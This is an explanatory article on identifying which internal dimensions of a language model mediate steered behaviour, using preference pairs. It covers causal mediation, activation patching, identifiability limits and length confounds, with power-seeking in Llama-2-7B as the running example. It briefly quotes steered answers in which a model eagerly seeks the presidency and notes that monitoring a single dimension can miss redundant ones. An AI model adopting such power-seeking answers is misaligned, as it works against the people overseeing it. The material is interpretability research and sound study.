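# Finding the internal dimensions that mediate a language model's behaviour from preference data, without ground truth

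## Steering vectors, mediators and preference pairs

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal state while it runs, without retraining. The usual method adds a fixed vector to that state at one point in the computation. The vector has thousands of entries, and often only some of them seem to matter for the behaviour in question. *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation* (Doan, Le and Nguyen, 2026) considers power-seeking, a readiness to give answers that favour acquiring power. An existing method produces a vector of 4,096 entries that makes the open model Llama-2-7B more or less power-seeking. The problem is to identify which of those entries transmit the effect.

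### Steering at one layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. For each token it holds a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds the update to them. Part of the update comes from attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and part from a multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. On the view that Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, summarise, it is a passive channel: heads and perceptrons put information into it for later layers to use. In Llama-2-7B it is 4,096 numbers wide, and each of the 4,096 coordinates is a dimension. (Much of the literature calls a dimension a neuron.)

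Now cut the model in two at some layer. The early part turns the prompt into a residual-stream vector h, and the late part turns h into probabilities for the next token. Steering replaces h with

h + αv

and leaves everything else alone. Here v is the steering vector and α its strength. At α = 0 the model runs as usual, and a negative α pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

Researchers commonly obtain v by subtraction or by training. For subtraction, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. For each question, they ran the model once with the answer letter that shows the behaviour and once with the other letter, and took the difference between the two hidden vectors. They then averaged the differences over many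 questions. For training, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, start from a vector of zeros and adjust it until adding it makes responses with the target behaviour more likely and responses with the opposite behaviour less likely. Doan and colleagues start from this method, which is called BiPO (bi-directional preference optimization).

Steering of this kind works in both directions. Cao and colleagues tested it on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using GPT-4 to rate answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 1.67 without steering, 2.38 at α = 1 and 1.2 at α = −1. Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths degrade the text, so they kept to a moderate range. Neither procedure favours vectors with few non-zero entries, so adding v alters the residual stream across its whole width.

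### Preference pairs and the preference margin

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. Take a question from Cao and colleagues, who remind the model how powerful the office is and then ask whether it would want to become President of the United States. A power-seeking response accepts with enthusiasm and talks of shaping policy and leaving a lasting legacy. The opposite response declines, on the ground that the pressure and responsibility are too great. (These two answers are in fact outputs of the steered model, at α = 2 and α = −2. The pairs used for training come from a ready-made collection by the AI company Anthropic, from which Doan and colleagues take 642 power-seeking examples for training and 200 for testing.)

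In this setting, the "preferred" response is the one the researcher wants to make more likely, whether or not anyone approves of it. In a study of power-seeking, that is the power-seeking response.

To turn a pair into a number, one compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two responses. Write q for the prompt, r⁺ for the preferred response and r⁻ for the rejected one. The preference margin is

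log π(r⁺ | q) − log π(r⁻ | q)

where π(r | q) is the probability of the whole response r after the prompt q, that is, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the log-probabilities are −52 for the power-seeking answer and −50 for the refusal. The margin is −2, so the refusal is about seven times as likely. If steering moves the two figures to −49 and −53, the margin becomes +4, a gain of 6. BiPO trains v to increase this gain.

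To compute the margin, one feeds both responses through the model and reads off their probabilities, so no human or second model has to judge newly generated text. The margin is also differentiable, which makes training and fast approximations possible. However, it only compares two fixed texts. The margin can shift towards r⁺ while the text the model generates hardly changes, so steering studies usually have a judge rate generated answers as well.

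### Causal mediation and activation patching

The field borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics to define what it means for a dimension to "transmit" a behaviour. In the textbook example, due to Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, and they take aspirin for it, which has its own effect on the disease. The drug therefore affects the patient's health both directly and through the aspirin, which is called a mediator.

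Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this analysis to language models, with neurons and attention heads in the place of the aspirin. Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model in their worked example gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Change "nurse" to "man" and the figures become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the change in the outcome when the input changes. They express it as a proportion, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (The logarithm of the ratio is a preference margin for a pair of one-word responses, and the new word raises it by about 4.5.)

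The total effect does not show which components produce it, so one also needs the indirect effect. This is the change in the ratio when "nurse" stays in the sentence but a single component, such as one neuron, is set to the value it takes when the word is "man". Any such change has passed through that neuron. The direct effect is the change when the sentence contains "man" but the neuron is held at its "nurse" value.

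Drug trials have to estimate a treatment's effect across groups, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. With a network, researchers can change any internal value, run the same sentence again and measure the effect directly. Vig and colleagues did this for each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. Intervening on ten heads together matched the effect of intervening on all 144. Results like this give reason to expect that a behaviour may depend on a small part of a model.

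Activation patching is the name for this experiment in a network. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, sets it out with two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the internal values.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component with its saved value from the Eiffel Tower run.

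If the output of the third run moves towards "Paris", the component carries some of what distinguishes the two prompts. One then repeats the third run for every component of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) reports that the patched output usually lands between those of the two unpatched runs, so the result is a matter of degree.

Patching is easy to combine with preference pairs. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to answer in prose and once with an instruction to answer in verse, and keep both answers. They then run the prose prompt, overwrite one attention head's activation with its activation from the verse prompt, and compute the log-probability of the verse answer minus that of the prose answer.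 They use this difference, the preference margin after patching, as the head's indirect effect. Strictly, one should subtract the margin before patching, but that margin is the same for every head on a given pair, so omitting it doesn't change how the heads rank.

### The mediating set

In the causal diagram of Doan and colleagues the prompt determines the residual stream at a chosen layer, and the residual stream determines the output. There is no way round. The layer as a whole is therefore a mediator of everything the model does, which is true and of no use, and the interesting question concerns parts of the layer. They define the mediating set of a behaviour B as the smallest set M of dimension numbers, out of 1 to d, for which

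E[B(Y) | do(h_M)] = E[B(Y) | do(h)]

Y is the output, B(Y) is a score for how strongly the output shows the behaviour, and E is an average. The "do" is Pearl's notation for an intervention, and h_M means the intervention changes only the dimensions in M. For example, if steering only dimensions 7, 310 and 2,954 raised the power-seeking score exactly as much as steering all 4,096, and no smaller set did the same, those three would be the mediating set.

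Requiring the set to be the smallest is a strong condition. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers who use patching test whether a set of components is sufficient, and typically don't claim that it is minimal. The definition also assumes there is only one smallest set, which may be false. Exact equality can't be achieved with noisy scores, so in practice the set only has to retain nearly all of the effect.

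Doan and colleagues use "direct effect" for the unwanted changes that steering causes in dimensions outside the mediating set. Vig and colleagues use the same term for whatever effect bypasses the mediator, which would be zero if the mediator were the whole layer. "Off-target change" is a safer term for the first meaning.

The practical problem is to find which of the 4,096 dimensions at one layer of Llama-2-7B mediate the behaviour. Testing them one at a time takes 4,096 interventions per example, which is feasible. But dimensions may act together, and there are 2^4,096 possible sets, a number with 1,234 digits. Mueller and colleagues give the number of possible sets as one reason why few studies use sets of neurons as mediators. CAS-BiPO, the method that Doan and colleagues propose, avoids testing every set by learning a mask over the dimensions together with the steering vector.

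### Why there is no list to check against

A ground-truth label is a known right answer used to train a method or check its results. Here, it would be a complete list of the dimensions that mediate power-seeking at layer 15 of Llama-2-7B. The labels in preference pairs show which of two responses is power-seeking, but not what happens inside the model when it produces either one.

No such list exists for a trained model, because no engineer assigned behaviours to dimensions, such as power-seeking to dimension 310. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people design the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what it learns.

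Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to carry out algorithms fixed in advance, so the components responsible are known. These models are useful for comparing search methods, but they are very different from the case considered here. One of the more elaborate has a residual stream of 64 dimensions and a single task, finding the right name to complete a sentence. The known components are whole attention heads and perceptrons, so even these models don't provide a list of the dimensions responsible. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) similarly cautions that what researchers identify in transformers compiled directly from programs may not carry over to models that acquired their mechanisms through ordinary training.

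### What a correct answer would be good for

The first benefit would be fewer side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of the Gemma 2 model. No activation steering method induced the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage elsewhere, for example to fluency or to performance on other tasks. Stronger steering generally increased both the effect and the damage. Doan and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to vectors that alter relevant and irrelevant dimensions alike. If they are right, leaving the irrelevant ones alone should remove some of the damage while preserving most of the effect. Testing this prediction requires measuring the damage, since even a small edit can do harm if it changes the wrong dimensions.

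The second benefit would be knowing how the model works. Mueller and colleagues imagine a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or merely on the mention of a demographic group, which often accompanies toxic text. Either kind of model would refuse toxic requests that mention such groups, but only the first is likely to behave sensibly when asked a harmless question about a demographic group. We can tell which kind a model is by finding the mediator.

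Steering alone does not show that a direction is part of the model's mechanism. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that the usefulness of classifier-derived directions for steering does not prove that the model uses them in its predictions, at least for directions found by simple classifiers. This also affects the definition of the mediating set. Patching inserts a value that the model itself produced on another prompt, whereas steering adds αv, which may create a state that no prompt would produce. If a set of dimensions reproduces the effect of steering, that is therefore evidence that the set mediates the steering effect. Showing that the same dimensions mediate power-seeking without steering requires separate evidence.

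Doan and colleagues list four difficulties in learning a sparse intervention. Mediator identification, the subject here, is the discovery of the mediating set of dimensions without ground-truth labels. The second difficulty is the trade-off between changing few dimensions and keeping the effect strong. The third is that training may collapse to a vector that changes nothing or one that changes everything. The fourth is choosing the threshold at which a dimension counts as included, which may differ between behaviours. Behavioural scores and a count of the altered dimensions measure progress fairly well on the last three, but not on mediator identification, because a wrong set of dimensions may steer the model just as well as the right one.

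## Why behaviour does not reveal which dimensions mediate it

### More unknowns than equations

A wrong set of dimensions can steer as well as the right one partly because preference pairs supply few constraints. Take one pair and let g be the gradient of its preference margin at the chosen layer. For Llama-2-7B this is a list of 4,096 numbers, one per dimension, and each number is the rate at which the margin rises when that dimension rises. (Steering adds the same vector at many token positions, so g sums the rates over those positions.) Write δ for the whole edit, αv. For a small edit,

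change in margin ≈ g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

If Doan and colleagues fixed in advance how much the margin should rise on each of their 642 training pairs, the edit would therefore have to satisfy 642 linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, one per pair. That would leave at least 4,096 − 642 = 3,454 independent directions in which the edit could change without affecting any training margin, to first order. Actual training constrains the edit even less, because the loss falls as the margins grow and doesn't set exact values for them.

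More pairs would help, but probably less than their number suggests, because pairs about the same behaviour are likely to have similar gradients, and a near-copy of an equation adds almost nothing. A researcher with the network's weights can compute every g exactly, but nothing in the data favours one solution over another.

The 642 equations could in principle still be enough to find δ, because the goal is a sparse edit, in which only a few entries of δ may differ from zero. Whether they are enough depends on how similar the dimensions are to one another.

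### Redundant dimensions

In a four-dimensional example where every pair has the same gradient, g = (2, 2, 1, 0), the edits (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0) each raise the margin by 2. The third edit has to be larger because the gradient is smaller in dimension 3. There are therefore three smallest sets of dimensions, {1}, {2} and {3}, which have the same effect on behaviour but don't overlap. The data rule out only dimension 4, where the gradient is zero.

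Asking for a small edit counts against dimension 3, where the push has to be twice as large, but leaves dimensions 1 and 2 tied. Minimising the sum of squared entries gives (4/9, 4/9, 2/9, 0), which isn't sparse. Minimising the sum of absolute values is the usual way to get sparse solutions, but (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both reach the minimum of 1, as does every mixture of them, such as (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0).

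The definition of the mediating set doesn't determine a unique set either, because it doesn't fix the values of the chosen dimensions. If the steering vector is fixed at (1, 1, 1, 1), the full edit raises the margin by 5, and the smallest set that reproduces this is {1, 2, 3}. If the values can change along with the set, (2.5, 0, 0, 0) also raises the margin by 5, so one dimension is enough. CAS-BiPO learns the vector and the mask together, so it is closer to the second case.

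### Dimensions that act together

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, and the effects of larger ones need not add up. Suppose a behaviour's strength equals max(h₁, h₂), the larger of two activations, and both are 0. Raising either or both to 3 raises the behaviour to 3. If both start at 3, setting only one of them to 0 changes nothing, because the other is still 3. Someone who tests one dimension at a time will therefore report two mediators if they raise each activation from 0, but none if they reduce each from 3 to 0.

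The gradient of max(h₁, h₂) gives yet another result. At h = (1, 0.9) it is (1, 0), so h₂ looks irrelevant. But raising h₂ by 2 increases the maximum to 2.9, compared with 3 for the same increase in h₁. The pattern reverses if we replace the maximum with min(h₁, h₂). Raising only one dimension from (0, 0) then has no effect, but setting either one to zero from (3, 3) reduces the minimum to zero.

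Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when several causes are each sufficient for it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most causal methods in interpretability test whether the effect would have changed without a given cause, so they systematically miss overdetermining causes. Mueller also expects redundancy to be common in neural networks. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, built so that either head alone produces the output. None of the three search methods tested found both heads.

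Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, worked out what this means for searches for the smallest set of connections that reproduces a model's output. They describe a network's components as inputs to logic gates: an AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an adder sums them. The smallest set therefore contains every input of the AND gates and adders, but only one input of each OR gate, which can be any of them.

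Any one of the inputs can survive, and in Chen and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 small, chance decided which one did. For a method that learns a mask over connections, the surviving input depended on the mask's initial values. CAS-BiPO's mask also starts from random values. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 sets of connections with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of sets disagreed. In one comparison, on a name-completion task with sets of 1,000 connections, searching by restoring activations as well as corrupting them lowered the average disagreement by about 90 connections for the mask-learning method, but by only about 5 for a gradient-based method.

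The gradient-based method had less disagreement to remove because, according to Chen and colleagues, it misses the inputs of OR gates altogether and so never selects some of them over others. Agreement between repeated runs is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right components.

### The choice of axes

The size of a mediating set also depends on the choice of coordinates. If we turn the axes of a two-dimensional space clockwise by 45 degrees, the edit (1, 0) is still the same arrow, but its coordinates become (0.71, 0.71). If we also adjust the later weights to undo the turn, the model computes exactly what it did before, even though the edit now uses two dimensions instead of one.

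*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. If the hidden vector and the steering vector are multiplied by any invertible matrix A, and the next layer's weights by the inverse of A, the two matrices cancel and the next layer's activations don't change. In Llama-2 the matrix should be a rotation, which preserves length, because the model rescales the residual stream by its length before each layer uses it. As Venkatesh and Kurapath note, this argument requires new weights, so it doesn't supply a second steering vector for the original model. It does show that sparsity depends on the choice of axes as well as on the behaviour. A typical rotation in 4,096 dimensions would spread a one-dimensional edit over all of them.

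There is more reason to single out the neuron axes of a multilayer perceptron than the axes of the residual stream. The perceptron applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the axes would change the computation. The residual stream has no such step, though training may still make some of its coordinates special. Doan and colleagues assume that parts of a network specialise in particular functions and that networks use sparse codes, and they derive from this that a small mediating set exists. Neither assumption implies that the specialised parts are coordinates of the residual stream, and some researchers instead look for sparsity among the features learned by sparse autoencoders.

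### When a sparsity penalty finds the right variables

CAS-BiPO deals with the surplus of unknowns by adding a penalty on the sum of the mask's entries. Statisticians know this kind of penalty from the lasso, a form of linear regression introduced in 1996. Given an outcome Y and a table X of possible predictors, the lasso chooses coefficients β that minimise

‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

where ‖β‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Many coefficients come out as exactly zero. The steering problem has the same form to first order: each preference pair is an observation, each dimension is a predictor, and the values of that predictor are the dimension's entries in the gradients of the different pairs.

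The lasso does not always keep the right predictors. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition under which it does so reliably as the data grow. Divide the predictors into the relevant ones, whose true coefficients β₍₁₎ are not zero, and the irrelevant ones. Let C₁₁ hold the correlations among the relevant predictors, and C₂₁ those between irrelevant and relevant ones. The irrepresentable condition is

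|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₍₁₎)| < 1

for every irrelevant predictor. To check it for one such predictor, regress it on the relevant ones, flip the sign of each resulting coefficient whose relevant predictor has a negative effect on Y, and add the coefficients up. The total must lie between −1 and 1. If it lies outside, the irrelevant predictor imitates the relevant ones too well, and no amount of data or choice of λ will reliably exclude it. (To guarantee success, the total must stay inside these limits by a fixed margin.)

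Their smallest example has three predictors. The outcome is 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, so x₃ has no effect on it. But x₃ equals ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ plus a little noise of its own, so the total is 4/3 and the condition fails. With 1,000 observations, the lasso selects the irrelevant x₃ first and never drops it. If the outcome is instead −2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise, the total is 0 and a suitable λ excludes x₃. The lasso fails in the first case because its penalty shrinks the true coefficients too far, and a correlated but irrelevant predictor makes up the difference.

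The irrepresentable condition becomes harder to meet as the number of relevant predictors grows. Zhao and Yu drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each setting and checked how many met it. With 8 predictors, one of them relevant, all did. With 256 predictors, 19.5% met it when 32 were relevant and none did when 64 were. Doan and colleagues set targets that would keep between 10% and 30% of 4,096 dimensions, which is similar to the proportion of relevant predictors in those 256-predictor settings. Gradients in a language model are not random draws of this kind, so the percentages don't carry over directly. Zhao and Yu also show that the condition holds with q relevant predictors if all correlations are below 1/(2q − 1). For 410 relevant dimensions, a tenth of the total, that bound is about 0.0012. The condition can also hold when correlations exceed the bound, but *Lasso-type recovery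 of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) confirms that highly correlated variables can easily violate it.

The same theory shows that the lasso can find the right predictors among far more candidates than there are observations, if the condition holds and the noise is well behaved. This weakens the counting argument, because 3,454 free directions do not by themselves rule out finding a sparse answer. Correlated dimensions are the more serious obstacle.

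None of this has been proved for CAS-BiPO, where the loss is not a squared error, the network is not linear, and the vector changes while the mask is being learned. But there is also no proof that CAS-BiPO recovers the mediating dimensions. Doan and colleagues show that the method targets the mediated effect if the learned mask matches the mediating set, and they assume that it does.

### Different vectors with similar scores

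Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the steering vector itself is generally not identifiable. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits (the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities) with respect to the hidden vector. Adding a small multiple αv of the steering vector v to the hidden vector changes the logits by approximately αJv. If some non-zero vector v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning that Jv₀ = 0, then v + βv₀ has the same effect as v for every number β, so infinitely many steering vectors work equally well. If v₀ is in the null space for every prompt, testing more prompts will not distinguish between these vectors.

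The proof is sound if such a v₀ exists, but one may not exist. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every dimension, roughly 50,000 by 4,000 in Venkatesh and Kurapath's example. A matrix with more rows than columns may have only zero in its null space, and they acknowledge that J could have full rank. They argue that its effective rank is far lower, at 57 for Llama-3.1-8B (which has 4,096 dimensions) and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B.

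However, they estimated the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, not from J. Later layers may still use directions in which the model's states rarely vary. And if each prompt contributes one vector, the estimated rank cannot exceed 200 for any model. Preference data don't have this problem, because 642 margins replace tens of thousands of logits, which makes a null space certain to first order.

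The experiments used these two models and five traits, including formality, politeness and truthfulness. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed v from 50 contrasting pairs of prompts, then added a random vector at right angles to it and compared the resulting texts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. The mean d was 0.119 for one model and 0.131 for the other, and values under 0.2 are by convention negligible. They also report similar effects from vectors with a cosine of −0.54, which are about 123 degrees apart.

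This is weaker evidence than it seems. The added vector has length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the length of v. If v is 10 units long, adding one unit turns it by less than 6 degrees, and one would expect similar text. When they matched the lengths in a separate comparison, the orthogonal vector changed the logits by 54% to 105% as much as v did. A vector in the null space would not have changed them at all. They explain this by saying that the orthogonal vector changes the output in many unrelated ways that don't add up to a change in the trait. That is plausible, but then a finer measure than the trait score could distinguish the two vectors. In another of their experiments, d is also around 0.7 for two traits, which is far from negligible.

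It is also doubtful that v had much effect. An earlier version of the paper, which covers three traits and scores them mainly by counting marker words, tests the orthogonal vector on its own. That vector reached between 96% and 102% of v's score. A random direction is unlikely to produce formality as well as the formality vector does. More probably, the score barely responded to steering, in which case any two vectors would look equivalent. The formality scores in that version seem to have been near 0.9 out of 1, so they had little room to rise.

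We can conclude only that a coarse behavioural score can fail to distinguish quite different vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath also list assumptions that would make the vector unique. For example, traits might vary independently, or the same trait might appear in several settings with different accidental correlations. They also list sparsity, provided that small groups of dimensions behave almost as if they were uncorrelated, a condition much like Zhao and Yu's. They leave a full test of these assumptions to later work.

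### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

In a very small network, a complete search can replace such arguments. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute logic gates such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that compute XOR without error. They then listed every way to interpret a sub-network's neurons as intermediate logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations, and found about 536 per sub-network.

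They also searched in the opposite direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate values would. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm. An investigator who stopped at the first success could have settled on either algorithm, in any of several locations, and the standard tests would not have ruled it out.

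Méloux and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the search on many networks. None had exactly one interpretation of its sub-networks, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only sub-networks that leave out more than 30% of the components. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow these to one. They also question rejecting an entirely different explanation merely because it involves one more node than its rival.

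It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many mechanisms can fit them, while a model that has to handle all kinds of text is far more constrained. Consistent with this, networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates. But the problem persisted in a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers contained 3,209 sub-networks that could each do those layers' part of the task. A set of preference pairs about one behaviour is closer to the single-gate case, because it tests a large model on a narrow task.

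### Control without a unique answer

This may not matter for steering, because someone who wants a less power-seeking model can use dimension 1 or dimension 2 if both work, without knowing which one the model uses. Méloux and colleagues describe this pragmatic position, which holds that an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control behaviour. By that standard, CAS-BiPO succeeds if its masked vector steers about as well as the full one and does less damage.

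That standard is reasonable, but it is weaker than Doan and colleagues' claim that the learned masks reveal which dimensions causally mediate a behaviour. On the pragmatic view, a mask identifies one set of dimensions that is sufficient for steering. Dimensions outside the mask may transmit the behaviour just as well, and the unsteered model may not rely on those inside it. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as whether different steering methods find overlapping dimensions.

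Suppose again that a behaviour depends on max(h₁, h₂), and that a search has found only h₁. Deleting h₁ will not remove the behaviour, because h₂ still produces it, and monitoring h₁ will miss the cases in which h₂ is responsible.

Even for control, an edit must work on more than the training pairs. In the four-dimensional example, edits to dimensions 1 and 2 were interchangeable because every pair had the gradient (2, 2, 1, 0). Suppose the gradient is (2, −1, 1, 0) on a new kind of prompt. The edit to dimension 1 still raises the margin by 2, but the edit to dimension 2 lowers it by 1. A preference pair built from such a prompt would have shown the difference between the two edits during training. The remaining ambiguity therefore depends partly on which pairs the researcher collects, and some methods, such as sparse shift autoencoders, rely on varied pairs to make their answer unique.

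## Choosing preference pairs that isolate the behaviour

The two responses in a preference pair nearly always differ in more than the target behaviour. One may be longer, warmer or formatted as a list. A method that relies on such pairs will find dimensions that mediate whatever differs between the responses, intended or not. In the pair about becoming President, the power-seeking answer accepts and the other declines, so a vector that makes the model agree to any proposal would also raise the preference margin. A question whose power-seeking answer is no, such as whether the model would give up the office early, would separate agreeableness from power-seeking.

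### A length dimension that looks like the right one

Suppose the power-seeking answer is the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs. Raising dimension 1, the true mediator, makes power-seeking answers more likely and adds 1 to the margin on every pair, so its average score is 1. Raising dimension 2 makes long answers more likely. It adds 1 to the margin on 90 pairs and subtracts 1 on the other 10, so its average score is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. If dimension 2's effect per pair were 1.5, its average would be 1.2, and it would rank above dimension 1.

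Training a vector on these pairs has the same problem. If an edit uses only dimension 1, every margin rises equally. Adding a small push on dimension 2, length, then improves 90 pairs and worsens 10 by the same amount each, so the total loss falls and training includes some of dimension 2 in the vector. A sparsity penalty helps only if the length effect is weak. With a squared-error loss, the total in Zhao and Yu's condition would be 0.8 in the case with the weaker length effect, which is within the limits, and 1.2 in the case with the stronger one, which is not.

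Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, because the average stays at 0.8 however many there are. Adding 80 pairs in which the power-seeking answer is shorter would make it longer in 90 pairs and shorter in 90. Dimension 2 would then average zero whatever its strength, while dimension 1 would still average 1. Discarding 80 of the 90 pairs in which the power-seeking answer is longer would also balance length, but would leave only 20 pairs.

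### How the margin itself rewards length

In *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B on tutoring dialogues. The preferred response was written by one of 21 human tutors, and the rejected one by a model fine-tuned to write like an average tutor. At full strength, steering made the replies longer. They attribute this to the loss, which sums log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response, so long tutor replies can contribute larger margins than short ones.

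When the preferred response is longer than the rejected one, a vector can increase the margin between their summed log-probabilities without promoting the behaviour. Suppose a vector raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 in both responses. If the preferred response has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40, the margin rises by 0.05 × 20 = 1. BiPO sums over tokens in the same way, so CAS-BiPO probably has the same problem.

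As a workaround, Lee and colleagues multiplied the vector by a smaller number when generating text. This weakens its effect on the persona as well as on length. When a judge model compared steered with unsteered replies, it found the steered reply closer to the tutor's style in 53.6% of comparisons at low strength and 58.2% at high strength.

### What human preference data reward

The responses in a preference pair can differ in many attributes besides the behaviour of interest, and these can affect which one people choose. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examined seven datasets of human choices between responses. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites vectors as sums of a few learned directions, on the differences between the two responses' text embeddings. They then estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of winning,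 holding length constant. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbot answers, Markdown formatting such as headings and lists raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In another dataset, writing paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations and may not be what moved the voters. Even so, a correlated attribute is enough to mislead a search for mediators. They also distinguish what people prefer from what a dataset can measure, which depends on how the responses were produced. Pairs sampled from several models at a high temperature (with much randomness) differed in style, tone and refusal, while pairs from one model asked for answers with diverse values differed more in topic.

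In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 response pairs from a collection used to train reward models, which predict how much people will like a response. When only one response used list-style formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then took reward models trained on this collection and tested them on response pairs rewritten to exaggerate one feature at a time. Averaged over five features, the correlation between the exaggerated feature and the reward model's choice was +0.36, compared with −0.12 for human judges. Training can evidently turn a mild imbalance in the pairs into a strong preference.

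Length is not always a serious confound. In the data analysed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and the difference is small in most pairs. Biases in human voting also do not necessarily carry over to a power-seeking dataset, where the label depends on what the answer expresses rather than on whether people liked it. The researcher therefore has to measure length, formatting and tone in the pairs used.

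### Ways to build cleaner pairs

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response removes the effect in the 60-token example, because both averages rise by 0.05 and the difference stays at zero. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, use such averages in a method called RePS, which steered four sizes of Gemma model better than BiPO did. RePS differs from BiPO in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the averaging contributed. Length still affects RePS through a weight on the preferred response. The weight grows as that response becomes less likely under the unsteered model, and RePS computes it from total log-probabilities, which are usually lower for longer texts. Averaging also corrects only the scale of the margin, so if preferred answers are mostly longer, a dimension that favours phrases typical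 of long answers still scores well.

A stricter remedy is to use responses that differ in a single token, as in the multiple-choice questions of Panickssery and colleagues, so that length, tone and format are identical. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors from 40 datasets of this kind on two chat models. They randomised whether the target answer was A or B, or Yes or No, so that neither token was consistently paired with the behaviour. Steering still worked better towards one letter or word than the other, and which one varied by dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Balancing the tokens keeps them out of the average difference, but the vector's effect evidently still depends on them. One-token pairs also test only which option the model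 picks, while the aim is usually to change what it writes.

For free-text answers, one can look for existing pairs that break the correlation. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set for reward models taken from Arena votes. It keeps pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. Pairs like these could serve as the 80 additional pairs in the length example.

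Where no such pairs exist, a language model can write them. To isolate one feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it, and compared the two rewrites. Comparing a rewrite with the original would also have picked up the rewriting model's own style. To correct the reward models, they added pairs in which the rejected response had the unwanted feature and the preferred one didn't. The reward models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting, which they attributed to overcorrection. To find mediators, it seems better to add the feature to the preferred response as often as to the rejected one.

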